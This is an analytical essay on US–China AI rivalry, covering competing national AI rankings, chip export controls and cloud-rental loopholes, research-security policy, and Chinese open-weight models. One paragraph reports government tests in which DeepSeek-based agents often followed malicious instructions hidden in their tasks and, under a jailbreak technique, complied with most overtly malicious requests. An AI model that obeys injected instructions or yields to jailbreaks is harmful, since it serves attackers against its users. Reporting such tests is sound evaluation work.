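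Stanford and the Chinese institute give the United States almost the same score, 78.60 and 78.44, but Stanford gives China 36.95 and the institute gives it 60.49. The institute's scores show the American lead shrinking from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025, while Stanford's two editions seem to show it growing.

The institute attributes the narrowing partly to patents per head, influential machine learning models and open-source activity. China gained more than ten points on the United States in each. The institute also found that the gap in venture investment had widened. As a state body, it has an obvious interest in showing Chinese progress, but it has ranked the United States first in all seven years of the index. Its consistent series is better evidence of a trend than two Stanford editions with different indicators, though only for what it chose to include.

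FNTV's result depends most on its definition. FNTV argues that AI has little economic value while it sits in a data centre, so the country with the most computing power gets limited credit for it. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about diffusion. But FNTV ranks China first and the IMF ranks it 30th, which is hard to reconcile, and only 5.2 points separate China from Finland in fifth place.

### When a ranked country objects

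The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-documented case of governments responding to a ranking. Every year it ranked about 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a local business. Governments changed laws to move up and advertised the results to investors.

In 2017, a draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, and the bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank later hired to investigate, found that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's result.

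One idea was to include Hong Kong's data in China's score, which would have raised the score without any change in either place. The staff instead altered some of the answers about starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her role. She was leading the IMF when the findings came out, and its board conducted its own review and kept her in the post.

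The bank also found irregularities in the 2020 edition's data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It suspended the report in August 2020 and ended it in September 2021.

None of the AI rankings appears to have had a case like this. But they share the feature that made the change easy, which is that a few altered answers can move a country several places when scores are close. Published data offer some protection, because outsiders can recalculate a Stanford score from the downloadable figures, whereas much of *Doing Business* rested on questionnaires that local experts filled in and World Bank staff interpreted. The bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, gives each economy separate scores for regulation, public services and efficiency, and no overall rank.

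## When policy rests on these measures

Governments seldom base AI policy on composite rankings. The American policies with the largest effects are based on simpler facts: where a chip is, how many months Chinese models are behind, where a researcher comes from, and which company trained a model. A law that uses the wrong rule to assign chips, researchers or models to countries can fail to cover what it was written to control.

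### Renting what Chinese companies may not buy

For three years, US export controls assigned AI chips to countries by location and ownership. From November 2023, a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips to China or to any company headquartered there, wherever that company planned to install them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, confirmed in May 2026 that this includes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)). US law therefore treated a chip sold to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba as a Chinese chip.

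The controls were based on the assumption that a company that couldn't buy chips would lack computing power, but such a company could rent it. The bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet is not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples of renting. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies.

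By early 2026, US rules were stricter about selling slower chips to China than about renting faster ones to Chinese companies abroad. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States and put safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Meanwhile, a Chinese company could rent faster Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and the rental required no licence.

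The Remote Access Security Act would let the government treat remote access as an export. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. Supporters mainly argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a customer who can still rent it. They also say that Chinese access to rented chips weakens Washington's bargaining position. The United States has used chip licences to secure rare earths from China, and a licence is worth less to a buyer who can rent something better.

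Opponents of cloud controls fear retaliation. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports. Both governments then backed down, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the new rule until November 9, 2026. Some opponents would rather keep cloud controls in reserve, because Washington can cut off access only once. Others expect data centre operators in Southeast Asia to switch to Chinese chips, although Tan notes that China currently has few to export.

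Two of the other objections seem weaker. One is that individual renters use too few chips to matter. That is true of INF Tech, whose 2,300 Blackwells are far too few to train a frontier model, but not of Tencent's 15,000 or of the total. The other is that rentals let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can see less there, so this is a better argument for allowing rentals in the United States than in Malaysia.

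### The November rule

The Commerce Department acted before Congress, with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). The timing suggests that the scandal did more to bring about the rule than any estimate of China's compute did. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

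The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule thus covers use as well as location and ownership, but it still counts a customer as Chinese based on where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

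Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 2,000 × 8 = 16,000

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

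INF Tech's Blackwells would exceed this limit about seven times over. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so a company that split up its work to stay below the limit would need unlinked sites. Supplying the million or so H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent would take nearly 1,400 such sites, each just under the limit. Evasion on that scale is implausible, so false identities and shell companies are probably the bigger danger.

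One of the rule's gaps is that it covers only overseas data centres. A chip that an American company installs in the United States is never exported, so Chinese companies can still rent it. If they move their work to American data centres, the US share of compute by location will rise even though Chinese companies are still using the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would cover those rentals. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

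The other gap is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. A data centre can run a recommender one day and train a language model on the same chips the next, so applying the exemption requires knowing what customers do with the chips. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor this.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore receive more chips without a licence, while an identical Malaysian-owned one would need one. This will probably increase American companies' share of Southeast Asian compute, whatever its effect on China's share.

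On November 17, the day after the Commerce Department announced the rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but the dispute over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

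### The same gap, opposite conclusions

People who argue about whether export controls work usually point to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators took the small gap as proof that the controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged DeepSeek's previous model, V3, to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and argued that a close contest made it more important to keep chips from China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also described China as close behind, but concluded that the controls had failed and that American companies were losing customers because of them.

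In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was not wide and was shrinking, and used this to argue for the freedom to train models on copyrighted works.

A large American lead has also served as an argument both for relaxing a restriction and for being wary of Chinese products. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended selling Nvidia's H20 to China on the grounds that it was only the company's fourth-best chip. In September, when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Lutnick said the Chinese company was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was therefore dangerous. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the first was about chips and the second about models.

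The pattern continued with Kimi K3. According to Shen, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in July 2026 that the lag had shrunk to weeks from the commonly accepted six to eight months. In November John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Someone who accepted Fedasiuk's estimate could argue either that the rule was urgent or that it came too late.

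The lag can't show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows what it would have been without them. Suppose Chinese models are five months behind. The controls added four months if the lag would otherwise have been one month, and nothing if it would have been five months anyway.

Evidence about how chip export controls affect companies is more useful than a leaderboard, which can't show whether the controls had any effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. This is one executive's account, but it is evidence that the controls had some effect.

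US policy has followed the lag only loosely. Washington opened the way to H200 sales when Epoch AI put the average lag at seven months, and restricted rentals when most estimates were between three and six. The estimates overlap too much to show clearly that the lead shrank between the two decisions, and the Megaspeed affair is a simpler explanation for the stricter policy than a smaller lead would be.

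### Treating foreign origin as a risk

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to stop economic espionage, but many of the programme's university cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. In 2021, MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage.

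A researcher's origin is easy to record, but it is a poor predictor of whether they will steal secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 10,000 Chinese-born researchers would pass on secrets. A policy that treats all 10,000 as suspects would wrongly suspect 99.9% of them. It would also miss people born elsewhere. One of the China Initiative's best-known convictions was of Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist who had lied about payments and a contract from China.

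Several studies have tried to measure the harm the initiative did. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) tracked researchers of Chinese descent through the addresses on their scientific papers. A later summary by Stanford's SCCEI reports that departures from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 of these researchers at American universities. About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.

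The 75% rise started from a low level. About 2.3% of the leading AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left American institutions each year. If that were the rate after a 75% rise, the earlier rate would have been about 1.3%, a difference of one departure a year for every hundred researchers. Chinese universities were also offering better jobs over the same period, so the initiative can't account for the whole increase.

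The effect on people who had not yet arrived may be larger. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese graduate students with others between 2016 and 2019. The ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by an estimated 2% to 6%. Comparing groups over time removes changes that affected all students equally, but it can't fully separate the effect of the initiative from that of the trade war and the general hostility of those years.

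Jia and colleagues (2024) studied a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, and the drop was larger when the influence of their papers was taken into account. None of these studies is specifically about AI, but they show that a policy aimed at a few people can change the behaviour of many others.

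There is also a real security argument for strict policies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Supporters of strict policies can add that the studies count lost papers but not prevented thefts, which nobody can observe. But the case against Ding was based on his actions, which included copying a large number of confidential files to a personal account, and employers can monitor for such copying without knowing where their employees were born.

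Later visa limits have varied in how closely they target a risk. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, which is narrower than a rule based on nationality. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", which could include most of AI. More than half of the authors at a leading AI conference took their first degree in China, so a policy based on origin would affect much of the talent that American labs recruit.

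### Chinese models in American software

The two House committee chairmen who warned in November 2026 of dependence on Chinese open-weight models recommend barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models instead. They say removing the Chinese models later could take years.

Download counts, which are part of their evidence, do not show how hard a model is to replace. DoorDash's answers to the chairmen suggest that dependence varies widely between uses, so a ban would cause little disruption in some and a lot in others.

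The counts also leave out what users gain. A company that runs free weights on its own servers saves money, keeps its data in the United States and can go on using its copy if relations with China break down. This argument is strongest for routine work such as summarising support calls, where a mistake does little harm, and much weaker for software that runs a power station.

Different dangers also call for different attribution rules. Data can leak to China if a company uses a service hosted there, so that risk depends on the server's location. The supply of new versions depends on who owns the developer. Hidden flaws in a model's behaviour come from its training, so they stay with the weights on any server. A ban based on origin addresses hidden flaws directly, but it also restricts many uses that carry no data-leak or supply risk.

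In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model in September 2025 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are reasons for caution whether DeepSeek is one month behind or ten. Because the results are about particular models, a government could require every model to pass the same tests, whatever its country of origin. Some flaws might escape any test, and this is the best argument for also considering who trained a model.

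The federal government has already applied an origin rule to one company. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems (Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026)). The order dates from July 24, 2026, but became public only in October. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and agencies can ask for exceptions.

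That phrase is hard to apply to products of mixed ancestry. It would presumably cover an American product that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether it covers a model that an American company trained on DeepSeek's answers, or one that uses DeepSeek's published training method with entirely different data. A strict reading could require agencies to trace the ancestry of every AI product they buy, which even the suppliers do not always know.

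China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and said it stretched the idea of national security too far. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the order as a ban on AI from Chinese companies in general, although the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports.

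A government can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, and the exemption reflects this. The versions of Qwen that Airbnb runs would stay available, but Beijing could delay or refuse a licence for a successor. The draft therefore makes the House chairmen's fear of losing access to new versions more plausible, even though the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

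The draft would also control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Washington had a similar policy on chips, which it began to abandon a month later. Sending a chip abroad counted as an export, but letting foreigners use it remotely did not. The two governments have different interests, because a Chinese company that serves foreigners over the internet keeps its model weights and can cut customers off, whereas a Chinese customer who rents an American chip gets useful computing from it for as long as the rental lasts.

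The United States has meanwhile dropped a similar control. The November rule formally removed export controls on the weights of advanced AI models, which were part of a Biden-era regulation that the government had never enforced.

### Whether countries compete at all

Some critics object to ranking countries at all. The economist Paul Krugman made the classic argument in "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession", a 1994 article in Foreign Affairs. His targets included Robert Reich, who had disagreed with Laura Tyson about which companies should count as American. Krugman thought the wider debate wrongly treated countries like rival companies. A sale for Coca-Cola is often a loss for Pepsi, but countries are also each other's customers and suppliers, and one can grow richer without making another poorer.

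Krugman tested this with American data. If foreign competition were holding down living standards, Americans' purchasing power should have grown much more slowly than their output, because they would be getting worse prices for their exports.

| Growth per hour worked, per year | 1959–73 | 1973–90 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.85% | 0.73% | 1.12 points |
| Purchasing power | 1.87% | 0.65% | 1.22 points |

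Slower output growth explains 1.12 of the 1.22 points, or about 92% of the slowdown. Worse terms of trade could explain at most the remaining 8%. Living standards had stagnated mainly because American productivity had, and that would have been true whatever Japan did.

The same reasoning applies to much of AI. If a Chinese model helps an American company answer its customers more cheaply, Americans are better off, even though China rises in the download rankings. Krugman warned that an obsession with competitiveness would lead to wasted subsidies, protectionism and bad policy in unrelated areas. OpenAI's use of the race with China in an argument about copyright looks like an example of the obsession spreading to an unrelated area.

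American politicians and companies often describe a race with China in which the first to build superhuman AI gains lasting dominance. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government had joined such a race, since its policies mostly emphasised practical applications. He argues that talk of a race could still start one, because each side would speed up for fear of the other. Both would also give less attention to safety and find it harder to cooperate.

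China's push to spread AI through factories fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account better than it fits a race to a single goal. But some leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, openly aim for AI that matches people at nearly any intellectual task. A race between companies could produce the same pressures even if neither government planned one.

The best reply to both critics concerns military power, where relative position does count. Economists often model a contest between two sides with strengths A and B by giving the first side a chance of winning of

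p = A / (A + B)

If A is 3 and B is 1, the first side wins 75% of the time. If both sides double their strength, the chance is still 75%, but if only the second side doubles, it falls to 60%. Doubling the capability of both countries' AI would make both richer in ordinary production, but it would not change either one's chance of winning a conflict. Krugman's argument was about living standards, and he accepted that countries compete for status and power.

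This reply justifies some comparisons much better than others. A government that fears cyberattacks needs to know how well a rival's models can attack networks like its own, and the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute come close to measuring that. The government learns almost nothing useful from patents per head or the number of AI laws. Racing may still be unwise for a government that cares about relative strength. If faster development makes a serious accident more likely for both sides, both can lose by trying to get ahead.

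### A measure that improved the rules

The early chip controls are the clearest case of measurement improving policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated as fast as the chips they replaced. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, together equivalent to 155,000 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

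If the government had measured only arithmetic speed, it would have seen at once that the new chips were nearly as useful for training. In October 2023 it replaced the test based on links between chips with limits on processing performance, which were closer to what the policy was meant to control. The change stopped legal sales of both chips.

The revision also left a gap because it ignored memory, the strength of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. China bought H20s equivalent to about 224,000 H100e in the 18 months to April 2025, or roughly 149,000 a year. Measured in H100e, legal sales had therefore hardly slowed, though they were falling as a share of a fast-growing world total. The revision was effective against chips for training large models but much less so against chips for running them. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20 as well, under criteria that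 now included memory speed.

The China AI Power Report Act, a bill introduced in August 2026, would require the US government to report every year for three years on how China's chips, data centres, computing capacity and models compare with those of the United States and its partners (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026)). The reports would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. Their usefulness would depend partly on whether they count computing capacity by where the chips are or by who uses them, because a count by location would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
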